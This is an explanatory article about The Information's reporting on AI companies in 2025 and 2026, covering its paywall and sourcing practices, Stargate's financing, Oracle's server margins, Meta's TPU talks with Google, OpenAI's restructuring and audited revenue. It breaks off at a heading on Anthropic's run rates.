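# The Information's reporting on AI companies in 2025: Stargate, OpenAI's restructuring, Meta's hiring and Anthropic's revenue

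## The Information and how it reports on AI companies

The Information is a subscription news site in San Francisco that covers the technology industry and, increasingly, finance. Jessica Lessin founded it in December 2013 after eight years as a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, and she still runs it. In 2025 the site published many exclusives about the companies building the most advanced AI systems. They covered the funding of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centers in the United States; the corporate structure of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; the revenue of its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude; Facebook owner Meta's hiring of researchers from rivals; and departures from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

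OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private companies throughout 2025, so they did not have to publish their accounts every quarter, as companies with shares on a US stock exchange must. Outsiders learned about their sales, losses and plans when the companies chose to announce them or when somebody leaked them. Much of The Information's AI coverage is based on such leaks.

### Ownership, readers and revenue

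Lessin started the company with family money and kept full ownership, according to *Inside (The) Information*, a 2016 profile in the Columbia Journalism Review. It has no venture capital investors. The Information put nearly all its articles behind a hard paywall from the beginning, when most paywalls still let visitors read a few articles free each month. It charges $399 a year for a basic subscription, as it did in 2016, and lists a Pro version with databases and company organization charts at $999.

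The Information had a staff of 19 when Lessin spoke to Owen (2016), in *The Information’s Jessica Lessin on how she’s scaling an already-expensive subscription product*, and has since grown to about 60. In October 2026, Katz (2026) reported in *The Information Promotes Nick Wingfield to Co-Executive Editor* that the outlet planned to hire more reporters and cover more subjects.

Few counts of The Information's readers are available, and they measure different things. Observers quoted by CJR guessed that it had around 10,000 members in 2016. The Financial Times reported 225,000 "users" in 2021, but that figure included people who had only signed up for newsletters. Business Insider put paid subscribers at about 45,000 in 2022. *The Information's Lessin explains its growth* (Roush, 2026) summarizes Lessin's comments on a September 2026 podcast and gives growth rates but no newer subscriber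 count. She said overall growth was in the "high 20s" percent in 2025, and that revenue and profit both rose 30% in the first half of 2026. The company is private, and these are Lessin's own figures.

Advertising and sponsorship led that growth. Lessin said subscriptions were holding up but were "the harder part of the business". Cartwright and Somaiya, who write the media newsletter Breaker, had earlier described strain inside the newsroom, where two well-regarded features reporters had lost their jobs. One of them, Paris Martineau, wrote that the company had laid off two-thirds of the features team. Lessin denied that there had been any layoffs.

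Lessin told Owens in 2021, in *Inside The Information's paywall strategy*, that about half of the publication's subscribers, or slightly fewer, worked in technology. The next year she said that a third worked in financial services. The Information describes its audience to advertisers as startup founders, venture capitalists and "technology decision makers".

### How an exclusive reaches the public

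Most of these stories start with a reporter who has followed the same few companies for a long time. Eventually a contact describes a meeting, reads out figures or hands over a document, such as a company's slides for investors. In an interview excerpted in *Lessin on how The Information's tech coverage differs* (Roush, 2025), Lessin credited the best stories to "gathering string around companies and people" and faulted larger newsrooms for moving good reporters onto very broad beats.

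The Information then publishes the story behind its paywall, where non-subscribers can read only the opening paragraphs of most articles. In a typical March 2025 article on Anthropic's revenue, the four short free paragraphs give the latest sales pace, attribute it to "a person who has seen the numbers" and compare it with the company's forecasts. Readers can see more of some stories by giving an email address (at least half of stories in 2021, Lessin told Owens). Otherwise, anyone without a subscription has to cite the remaining details from another outlet whose reporters read the whole article.

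Other outlets quickly repeat The Information's reports. In January 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank would each put $19 billion into Stargate. The first Reuters version, Mishra's *OpenAI, SoftBank each commit $19 billion to Stargate data center venture*, was a single sentence crediting The Information. The Indian site ThePrint republished it automatically, with a disclaimer of responsibility for the content. A fuller version, Reuters' *OpenAI, SoftBank commit US$19bil to Stargate AI data centre* (2025), added the ownership shares and noted that SoftBank's was inferred from remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics passed on more of the paywalled text, including what the other investors were expected to contribute. Its article began by stating as fact that the two companies "will both invest" the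 money and named The Information only in the next sentence.

The claim in all of these places came from one report. Reuters added one piece of reporting of its own, a request for comment, to which OpenAI and SoftBank "did not immediately respond". That is weak evidence either way, because a company that doesn't respond immediately may be preparing a denial, may have a policy of ignoring leaks, or may not have read the request yet. Firmer evidence, if it comes at all, comes later from an announcement, a contract or a regulatory filing.

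Reuters' *Anthropic hits $3 billion in annualized revenue on business demand for AI* (2025), published in May, was an exclusive based on the agency's own sources, so it gave outsiders a second, separate source on the company's growth.

Lessin's answer to the complaint that paywalls keep important news from the public is that other outlets repeat the reporting. Millions of people can learn what is in a story that a subscription publication broke, she told Scire (2021) in *The Information’s Jessica Lessin built a newsroom she wanted to work in*. Five years earlier, she had told Owen that pick-up by big news organizations was also an important source of subscriber growth. Her argument holds well for a headline number, but other outlets repeat qualifications less reliably because a one-sentence wire item has no room for them.

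### What the sourcing phrases mean

The attribution "a person who has seen the numbers" means that the claim rests on one source, who looked at the figures instead of hearing about them from someone else. Readers can't tell from it whether that person works at Anthropic, owns part of it or was deciding whether to invest. They also can't tell whether the reporters saw the document themselves, or whether the figures came from finished accounts or a sales slide.

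Other ways of citing sources have different weaknesses. The Stargate story cited Altman "speaking to colleagues", which identifies him as the speaker but not the person who passed on his words. A chief executive addressing staff may also be trying to encourage them. Reuters relied on "three people familiar with the matter" for its figures on OpenAI's expected revenue. Three sources are better than one if they know the facts independently, but if all three read the same presentation, they confirm only what was in it.

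Unnamed sources also have their own reasons for talking to reporters. An employee may want to stop a decision they dislike, or may hold shares and want strong sales reported. Existing investors gain if news of fast growth reaches potential investors in the next funding round. Someone who saw a company's investor slides and declined to invest has less reason to keep them confidential, and a rival company may be happy to talk about a competitor's thin margins or stalled negotiations. Executives sometimes leak their own plans to see how people react. These are general incentives, and the published stories seldom include enough detail to show which of them motivated a source.

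Lessin told Owen that companies, sources and "all sorts of people" constantly mislead reporters, particularly over stories that are tough on their business. Invented figures are probably a smaller danger than selective disclosure, since a false number is likely to come out when the company eventually files accounts. Selective disclosure is harder to catch, because an investor who wants a high share price can pass on an accurate growth rate without mentioning the losses.

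### The terms behind the figures

Most leaked figures about AI companies are one of three kinds, and summaries often mix them up.

*Annualized revenue*, or run rate, is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. It measures the current pace of sales rather than revenue already earned over a year. *Recognized revenue* is what a company records for a period under accounting rules and reports in its financial statements. If a customer pays $1,200 in advance for a year's service, the company recognizes $100 of it each month.

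Annualized revenue and full-year revenue differ widely for a company that is growing quickly. Suppose monthly sales start at $100 million in January and rise by $10 million every month, reaching $210 million in December. Revenue for the year is $1.86 billion. Annualized revenue in December is $210 million times 12, or $2.52 billion, about 35% more. Both numbers are correct, and a headline could use either for the same company in the same year. Reuters warned its readers about this in the May 2025 story because it had an annualized figure for Anthropic and a full-year total for OpenAI, and could not determine OpenAI's run rate. Using a run rate also means assuming that the latest month was ordinary, so a large one-time sale in that month is counted twelve times.

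An *investor projection* is a forecast that a company shows to current or possible investors. It states a plan, which a company raising money has reason to make attractive. A projection usually has more than one version. The March 2025 item on Anthropic distinguished a "base case", the outcome the company thought most likely, from an optimistic case twice as high, and a summary that quotes only the higher figure gives a different impression of the same document. Projections can also turn out too low. *How Anthropic Could Hit $100 Billion in Annualized Revenue This Year*, a 2026 article by Muppidi in The Information, compared Anthropic's leaked targets for the end of that year with a sales pace the company had just announced. That pace had already passed the lower target with about eight months to go.

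A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Unlike a charity, it has shareholders and can pay them. Much of the 2025 reporting on OpenAI concerned its move to this form.

### What investors pay for

A venture capitalist deciding what to offer for shares in an AI company wants to learn how fast its sales are growing before other bidders do. A hedge fund cannot easily buy shares in a private AI company, but it can trade shares in the listed companies that supply its chips or rent it computers. When Lessin introduced a $10,000-a-year subscription for professional investors in 2016, she told Owen that they could "literally directly profit" from some of the site's scoops. The extra money bought monthly conference calls and briefings, where only these subscribers would hear material that reporters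 had gathered but the site had not judged broadly useful enough to publish.

These readers influence what reporters look for. Lessin told Scire that her subscribers wanted to understand why people use a product, how a business makes money and how it might do so in ten years. For AI companies, that means sales, margins, chip supply, the ownership of data centers, and which executive reports to whom. The databases that The Information sells cover similar subjects: generative AI startups, AI chips, data centers and likely takeover targets. This focus is unusually good for finding out whether an AI company can pay for what it has promised to build. The Information has less commercial reason to cover questions with little effect on a share price, such as how carefully a company tests a model before releasing it.

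The pull is not absolute, since articles promoted on the site in 2026 included ones about hackers using AI models to attack banks and about talks between Google and the Pentagon over classified work. Lessin acknowledged to Scire that some subscription publications narrow their perspective by catering too much to their subscribers, but she thought the bigger problem was that too few outlets break important and true stories.

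### Closeness to the industry

The most persistent criticism of the outlet is that its founder is a friend of the people it covers. CJR set out the connections in detail. Lessin was at Harvard at the same time as Mark Zuckerberg. In 2010 Zuckerberg bought a startup owned by Sam Lessin, her future husband, and hired him at Facebook, where he became a vice president. Zuckerberg was a groomsman at their wedding in 2012 and a guest at The Information's launch party the following year. Sam Lessin left Facebook in 2014 and later wrote a weekly column for the site. A 2020 New York Times profile also noted Lessin's ties to technology leaders, but said her reporters had become known for "sniffing out the industry's misdeeds". The Information's subscription page still advertises Zuckerberg's praise, and Lessin interviewed him in July 2025, during Meta's recruiting drive.

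Lessin replied that soft coverage would be bad for business. She told CJR that subscribers work in the industry and would notice if The Information failed to write what they know to be "true and tough". CJR offered some support for this by citing The Information's 4,000-word investigation of Tony Fadell, the founder of the smart-home company Nest, in which a Nest executive called him a "tyrant bureaucrat". So many people tried to read it that the site crashed, and Fadell later announced that he was stepping down. The investigation is real evidence that the outlet was willing to offend a powerful man, but Nest belonged to Google, so it doesn't settle how the outlet treats Zuckerberg's company, where the personal tie is closest.

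Sponsorship money raises a newer version of the same worry. Digiday's *The Information's Jessica Lessin on five years of subscription journalism* reported that after five years in business, The Information drew over 90% of its revenue from subscriptions and had no salesperson. It now acknowledges business deals with companies it covers and states that these "never affect coverage", which outsiders cannot directly check. When it started a daily video show in July 2025, the launch sponsor was Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, according to Axios' *The Information launches new video product called TITV* (2025). Axios' *The Information bets bigger on video with new AI show* (2026) reported that by September 2026 its chief advertising officer expected video to become an eight-figure business by 2027, meaning at least $10 million a year. For comparison, its 45,000 subscribers in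 2022 would have brought in about $18 million if all had paid the basic price.

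## Stargate and the computing deals

Training and running AI models takes data centers full of specialized chips. At the start of 2025, OpenAI depended on Microsoft for most of its computing capacity, and Stargate was its plan to add far more through other suppliers. The Information reported mostly on who would pay for it.

### The first $100 billion

On January 21, 2025, Altman appeared at the White House with President Trump, SoftBank's chief executive Masayoshi Son and Larry Ellison of Oracle, a database company that also rents out servers. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate was a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in computing infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. It would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and Son was chairman. The first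 shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, but the announcement did not give how much each would invest.

Musk, who ran xAI and held a White House post at the time, claimed that the partners did not have the money. The next day, Altman told colleagues where some of it would come from, and The Information based its story about the two $19 billion commitments on his remarks. Altman also said that OpenAI would effectively own 40% of the venture. Oracle and MGX would probably contribute a combined $7 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics.

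These sums come to $45 billion. OpenAI's $19 billion would be 42% of that, close to Altman's 40%, which suggests that the figures belong to the same plan. The partners would still have to raise the other $55 billion of the first $100 billion, and they expected to borrow much of it. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* separately reported that part of the $100 billion would be debt, which SoftBank would have to raise.

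Musk's criticism therefore had some basis. The partners themselves had promised less than half of the first $100 billion, and OpenAI would have to raise its $19 billion share, because that was almost as much as it had raised in its history.

### What OpenAI told investors in February 2025

The next month The Information reported that OpenAI had told investors it expected Stargate to provide three-quarters of its computing power by 2030, with SoftBank supplying much of the money. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Stargate pivot highlights rift with Microsoft over future AI computing needs* repeated more of the forecasts. OpenAI wanted data centers with 8 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, roughly the output of eight nuclear reactors. It planned to spend over $320 billion on computing between 2025 and 2030, half of it on training models.

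That averages more than $50 billion a year, while OpenAI projected revenue of $12.5 billion for 2025 and $28 billion for 2026. It would need outside funding to cover the gap. OpenAI expected to use up nearly $7 billion of cash in 2025 and about $20 billion in 2027, and did not expect a profit until the end of the decade. All of these figures are investor projections.

The same forecasts showed that OpenAI hoped to fund its share of Stargate with about half of the $40 billion it was raising, according to Data Center Dynamics. That is close to the $19 billion that Altman had mentioned. At least $30 billion of the $40 billion was to come from SoftBank, so much of OpenAI's contribution would have been SoftBank's money, on top of SoftBank's own $19 billion and the debt it had to raise.

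The forecasts showed Microsoft providing a smaller share of OpenAI's computing, although under the companies' contracts OpenAI's spending with Microsoft would still rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $28 billion in 2028. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier since 2019, except that OpenAI had also begun to work with Oracle in 2024. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged exclusivity for a right of first refusal, which gave it the first chance to provide any new capacity OpenAI wanted.

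OpenAI and Microsoft both had reasons to loosen the arrangement. Altman had reportedly worried in October 2024 that Microsoft could not deliver servers fast enough for OpenAI to keep up with xAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expected a surplus of computing power by 2027 or 2028 and preferred to rent it cheaply then rather than build too much before that. Microsoft was also a large shareholder in OpenAI, so it stood to gain from OpenAI's growth whoever supplied the servers.

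### Delays, then five sites

The Wall Street Journal published the first detailed account of trouble in July, when Brown and Jin (2025) reported in *SoftBank-OpenAI's $500-bn AI project struggles to take off* that the new company had not completed a single data center deal in six months. SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed over important terms, including where to build. The immediate goal had shrunk to building one small data center by the end of the year, probably in Ohio, according to a summary by TipRanks. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed without SoftBank to pay Oracle more than $30 billion a year.

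Two months later, SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle published much larger numbers in a joint release that named five new sites (SoftBank, 2025). With the first campus in Abilene, Texas, and some projects with CoreWeave, which rents out AI servers, the sites brought Stargate to nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and over $400 billion of investment over three years. Oracle would develop three of the sites under an agreement worth more than $300 billion over five years. SoftBank and OpenAI would develop the other two, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas. Part of the Abilene campus was already running, and OpenAI had started early training work there.

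The release also broadened the meaning of "Stargate", which in January had been the name of a new company with four shareholders. By September the partners were calling it OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included the Oracle contract and the CoreWeave projects. They said they were on course to secure the full "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment" of January by the end of 2025, although OpenAI's January announcement had not mentioned gigawatts.

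### Nvidia's letter of intent

One day before that release, OpenAI signed a letter of intent with Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, for at least 10 GW of data centers with Nvidia systems (OpenAI, 2025). Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into use, starting in the second half of 2026. OpenAI would use Nvidia's money to help build data centers full of Nvidia's chips. Critics worried that such circular deals made demand for the chips look stronger than it was.

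Nvidia's shares rose 4% on the news, although the companies had only a letter of intent, not a contract. In December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that there was still no definitive agreement and that Nvidia's sales forecasts did not depend on the deal. Roytburg (2025), in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*, also found a warning in Nvidia's quarterly filing that there was "no assurance" it would complete the investment.

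At the end of January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI had stalled because of doubts inside Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense", but also said that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*). Three weeks later, eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026) reported that the companies had replaced the plan with a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares.

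### A joint venture without staff

In February 2026 The Information published its fullest account of what had happened to Stargate. It called the joint venture a "shelved idea" and cited three people involved who said it had hired nobody and was not developing any data centers. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* repeated these details and added that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had declined to comment. Anissa Gardizy, who covers data centers for The Information, wrote that people in the industry, and even inside OpenAI, had long joked that Stargate was more of a "vibe" than a master plan.

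The reason was largely OpenAI's weak credit. After the White House event, OpenAI employees searched the country for sites to build the company's own campuses. Lenders were reluctant to commit billions to a company with heavy losses and an unproven business. They offered much better terms if a more creditworthy tenant such as Oracle signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, another summary of The Information's reporting. OpenAI therefore went back to its partners and dealt with each separately.

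OpenAI agreed with Oracle to share the cost of delays and overruns, as well as any savings. It argued with SoftBank over Milam County, where it had hoped to build a data center itself for the first time. OpenAI staff flew to Japan several times in September and October 2025 to negotiate with Son. They agreed that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, would develop and own the campus, while OpenAI would design it and sign a long lease. In January 2026 OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, far less than the $19 billion each that Altman had described a year earlier.

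The Information also reported that OpenAI had missed its goal of securing 10 GW through Oracle and SoftBank by the end of 2025, although the partners had said in September that they were on course to reach it. To make up for the shortfall, OpenAI signed deals with Amazon, Google and the chipmakers AMD and Cerebras. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave a more favorable explanation at Davos, saying the company deliberately worked through partners to protect its balance sheet. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that can borrow only at high interest rates has good reason to let others borrow instead.

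The Financial Times reached a similar conclusion that spring, reporting that OpenAI had in practice abandoned the joint venture, and OpenAI called Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. OpenAI had also paused a project in Britain, and Microsoft had taken over OpenAI's planned lease in Norway. In March, after Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI would not expand the Abilene campus, Gardizy added that OpenAI had turned down the expansion several weeks earlier. The September total had included a possible 600 megawatts near Abilene.

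### What OpenAI's partners are building

Construction continued all the same, and work in Milam County began in October 2025. OpenAI put its computing capacity for 2025 at about 1.9 GW, more than three times its 2024 capacity, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*.

The largest lease came on August 17, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year agreement with SB Energy for a campus on the site of a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI is leasing about 8 GW of computing capacity. The first 0.8 GW should be ready in 2028, with construction running until 2032. OpenAI will start paying only when completed capacity becomes available. Some headlines, including *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), gave the size as 10 GW, which is the amount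 of new power generation the developers plan.

Nvidia is guaranteeing OpenAI's lease for the project, which OpenAI could not easily have financed on its own credit. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying rent, Nvidia will generally cover the difference between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and whatever the owners recover from a new tenant or a sale. The guarantee covers the first 4.25 GW and is capped at $105 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, which cites Nvidia's securities filing. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any payments.

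Much of the Ohio campus is still being planned. It needs about 9.2 GW of gas-fired power stations, but the developer is so far seeking approval for roughly 2 GW, with construction due to begin in early 2027. In July 2026 Ohio's environmental regulator asked for more information about wetlands and endangered species before it would continue reviewing a water-quality application.

Oracle's part is further along. On November 20, 2026, Oracle said it had secured all the money it needed to fulfill its contract with OpenAI. The Abilene campus was nearly complete, and the next one, in Shackelford County, Texas, had all its permits. Oracle also said in advance that any media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong". *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) points out that Oracle did not identify the reports it had in mind. Oracle's shares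 rose as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading.

Firm evidence supports part of Oracle's claim. Earlier in the month the company had raised about $9.9 billion from new shares and $10 billion from bonds, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The bonds pay between 7% and 8.65% interest. The rest of the plan relies on supplier financing and on customers providing hardware and paying in advance. Even if all of that arrives, it would cover only building the data centers, and OpenAI must still find more than $300 billion to pay for using them.

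### Whether Stargate failed

The case that Stargate failed rests on the January 2025 announcement, when Altman and Son presented a company that would own data centers and begin deploying $100 billion immediately. A year later that company had no staff and no projects. OpenAI could not borrow on acceptable terms, and it ended up renting data centers it had wanted to own. The Journal, The Information and the Financial Times each reported this from people involved, and none of the three partners disputed The Information's version when asked.

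The argument that Stargate continued is based on the data centers being built. Oracle has almost finished one large campus and is about to install chips in another, and SoftBank is still OpenAI's partner in Texas and Ohio. Corporate structures often change between an announcement and a contract, and an AI developer cares more about when it gets the chips than about who owns the data center.

The evidence suggests that the joint venture failed and the construction program partly succeeded. But OpenAI's later use of the name makes the program hard to judge against its own targets. If Stargate covers all of OpenAI's computing, any contract with any supplier counts toward the $500 billion. The February 2025 forecast has the same problem. Under the broad definition, Stargate will provide all of OpenAI's computing in 2030, but it will probably provide none if the name still means the joint venture.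 Operating capacity is a better test, and most of the capacity the partners have announced is not yet operating.

### Oracle's margins on Nvidia chips

Oracle's contract with OpenAI also raised the question of how profitable it is to rent out AI chips. In September 2025 Oracle's executives forecast $381 billion of revenue over five fiscal years from renting specialized servers to OpenAI and other AI developers, and its shares soared. On October 7 The Information reported, based on internal Oracle documents, that the business had "razor-thin" gross margins, meaning that little of its revenue was left after the direct costs of providing the service.

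In the three months to the end of August, Oracle took in about $900 million from renting out servers with Nvidia chips and made a gross profit of $125 million, a margin of 14%. The margin for the whole company was close to 70%, according to a column in The Information the same day. The finance site Parameter, citing the story, reported that the margin on Nvidia servers had ranged from under 10% to slightly over 20% over the previous year, and that including some omitted depreciation could have lowered it by another 7 percentage points.

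Oracle's shares fell as much as 7% during the day. Sosnick (2025), in *An Inconvenient Piece of News*, a market commentary for Interactive Brokers, said the article triggered the fall. The following week Oracle said it expected a gross margin of 35% on AI infrastructure, and the shares rose by more than 5% before slipping slightly, according to Tiger Brokers' *Oracle Anticipates 35% Gross Margin on AI Infrastructure*.

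Oracle's forecast of a 35% margin was consistent with the leak. The leaked 14% was the result for one quarter of a young business, and new data centers cost money before they fill with paying customers. But Oracle also wanted to reassure its shareholders when it made the forecast. On the $381 billion of revenue Oracle had in mind, a 14% margin would leave about $53 billion of gross profit and a 35% margin about $133 billion.

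### Meta and Google's chips

On November 24, 2025, The Information reported that Nvidia faced a threat from the AI chips Google designs, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Google had until then only rented out TPUs inside its own data centers. Efrati wrote in *Google Further Encroaches on Nvidia’s Turf With New AI Chip Push* that Google was talking to Meta and other customers about running TPUs in their own data centers. Meta was considering spending billions of dollars on this from 2027, and might rent TPUs from Google in 2026.

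The part about Meta came from one person familiar with the talks, according to The Decoder. The story also described a goal inside Google's cloud division of winning business worth as much as 10% of Nvidia's annual revenue, or about $20 billion of roughly $200 billion. The source for that was someone with knowledge of executives' internal comments.

Nvidia's shares fell as much as 7% the next day, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia hit after report Meta may spend billions on Google AI chips*. They recovered to close 2.6% lower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia shares drop on report Meta may buy AI chips from Google* (2025). Meta did not comment. Nvidia replied publicly that its technology was "a generation ahead" of its competitors', but did not address whether the talks were taking place.

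In February 2026, The Information reported that Meta had signed a deal worth several billion dollars to rent TPUs over several years, citing a person involved in the talks. Meta and Google declined to comment to Reuters (*Meta signs multi-billion-dollar deal to rent Google AI chips, The Information reports*, 2026), so the confirmation came from the same outlet as the original story. The confirmation covered only the rental, and Meta was still considering whether to buy TPUs for its own data centers, the possibility that had alarmed Nvidia's shareholders in November, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*. A few days before the rental story, Meta had announced that it would buy millions of chips from Nvidia and AMD.

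## OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's revenue

OpenAI's computing plans depended on outside investors, who by 2025 wanted ordinary shares in return for their money. To issue those shares, OpenAI needed a new corporate structure and Microsoft's consent. The Information followed the negotiations through forecasts OpenAI had given its shareholders, and its reporting on Anthropic's sales also drew on private figures. Readers can now check many of the numbers, because OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 have leaked and Anthropic published its own in October 2026 when it applied to sell shares to the public.

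### From capped returns to ordinary shares

Altman, Musk and nine others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled. Investors in the subsidiary could receive a share of future profits up to a fixed cap. OpenAI told these investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to a Financial Times article that The Irish Times republished in May 2025.

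Later investors expected more than capped profits. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that it would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) outside the control of the nonprofit's board. It raised $6.6 billion in October and agreed to a $40 billion round the following March. Investors in both rounds could recover some or all of their cash if the conversion failed. One person close to the company told the Financial Times that raising $40 billion with capped profits was "not achievable".

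Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, also had to approve the change. On December 26, 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had been negotiating four points since October: the size of Microsoft's stake, whether it would remain OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, how long it could use OpenAI's technology, and whether it would keep taking 20% of OpenAI's revenue. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs For-Profit Move Amid Talks With Microsoft* attributes the list to a person who had spoken with Altman about the talks, so the reporters got it secondhand and from OpenAI's side.

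In early May 2025 OpenAI dropped the most disputed part of its plan. The nonprofit would keep control by nominating the new company's directors, and would also own a substantial stake. The business would still become a PBC with ordinary shares, as investors wanted, but Microsoft had not yet agreed. A week later the Financial Times reported, citing three people with direct knowledge of the talks, that Microsoft was offering to accept a smaller stake in exchange for access to technology OpenAI developed after their contract ended in 2030.

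### The plan to pay Microsoft less

Also in May, The Information reported that OpenAI's forecasts for investors showed Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue falling by at least half by the end of the decade. The forecasts assumed a concession that Microsoft had not made. A person who had spoken with a senior Microsoft executive involved in the negotiations said Microsoft still hadn't approved OpenAI's changes.

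In September The Information reported that OpenAI had told some shareholders the share of its revenue going to commercial partners, meaning Microsoft, would fall from just under 20% in 2025 to roughly 8% by the end of the decade. The original agreement entitled Microsoft to 20% through 2030. The reduction would let OpenAI keep over $50 billion more. In a year with $100 billion of revenue, paying 8% instead of 20% would save OpenAI $12 billion.

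The headline said OpenAI was "to Gain $50 Billion", but the article described a projection. The sum depended as much on OpenAI's sales forecasts as on Microsoft's consent. Even if Microsoft's share of revenue fell by the full 12 points on the first day, OpenAI would need about $417 billion of revenue to save $50 billion, compared with its 2025 revenue of $13 billion. OpenAI expected the share to fall over several years.

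### The October 2025 agreement

On September 11, 2025, OpenAI said it was close to a settlement with Microsoft and that its nonprofit would receive at least $100 billion in equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025). The companies announced final terms on October 28. Fortune reported that Microsoft received about 27% of the new OpenAI Group PBC, worth around $135 billion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and received about 26%, or roughly $130 billion at the same valuation.

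Microsoft gave up its cloud exclusivity, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology until 2032, two years longer than before. This includes models that reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Altman describes as systems that surpass human abilities. An independent panel must verify any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods end when the panel verifies such a claim or in 2030, whichever comes first. Microsoft has no rights to OpenAI's consumer devices.

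Under the October terms, OpenAI would keep paying the revenue share until the panel verified AGI, though over a longer period. The companies amended their agreement again in April 2026. According to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the amendment allowed OpenAI to offer its models and products on other companies' platforms. It also removed the link between the revenue share and AGI. OpenAI would instead pay the same percentage through 2030, up to a cap on the total.

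OpenAI therefore did not obtain the 8% rate it had shown shareholders. A cap can still bring its average rate over the whole period below 20%, because OpenAI owes nothing on further sales once it reaches the limit. Whether it saves $50 billion depends on the size of the cap and how fast its revenue grows.

Microsoft's annual report offers only a rough check, because the $24.1 billion of revenue the company recorded from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 combines revenue-share payments with purchases of cloud services. Wall Street analysts wanted to know how much came from each. One of them, Jackson Ader of KeyBanc, said he would think better of Microsoft's AI business if more of the money came from cloud services.

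### Regulators and critics

OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, said his office would not oppose the plan in court. He credited his staff's year-and-a-half investigation for concessions on safety, the use of charitable assets and OpenAI's commitment to stay in California. Regulators can demand a company's internal documents, so they had little need for leaked forecasts.

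The public objections were about control and charitable purpose, and would apply whether Microsoft took 20% of revenue or 8%. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, warned that the May plan could move the wealth and power created by AGI from the public to investors. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, argued that the charity was still handing its assets and technology to private owners.

Musk asked a federal court in late 2024 to block the conversion. His filing alleged that links between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft gave OpenAI competitively sensitive information. The restructuring went ahead in October 2025 while his case continued.

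### OpenAI's revenue in 2025

In July 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had just passed $10 billion in annualized revenue. It called the company's goal of $13 billion for the year "more than reasonable", even without the $3 billion a year that SoftBank had promised to pay for OpenAI's products.

The results became public in June 2026, when Zitron published figures from audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* (2026), which the Financial Times also verified. OpenAI had met its revenue goal almost exactly. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

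SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025, according to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the accounts. That was far less than the promised $3 billion. Without SoftBank's payment, OpenAI's revenue would have been about $12.2 billion, slightly below The Information's forecast.

Other coverage made the result look stronger. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that revenue had beaten the company's own target. 杨 put that target at $10 billion, well below the goal The Information had described in July.

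OpenAI spent $34 billion during the year and had an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Its net loss was $38.5 billion because the restructuring produced a non-cash loss of $41.6 billion on convertible interests and warrants, partly offset by other items. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, including $10.6 billion for research and development and $6.0 billion in costs of revenue. A 20% revenue share would have been about $2.6 billion and was probably counted in costs of revenue, since OpenAI's other payments to Microsoft totaled less than $0.6 billion.

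### Anthropic's reported run rates

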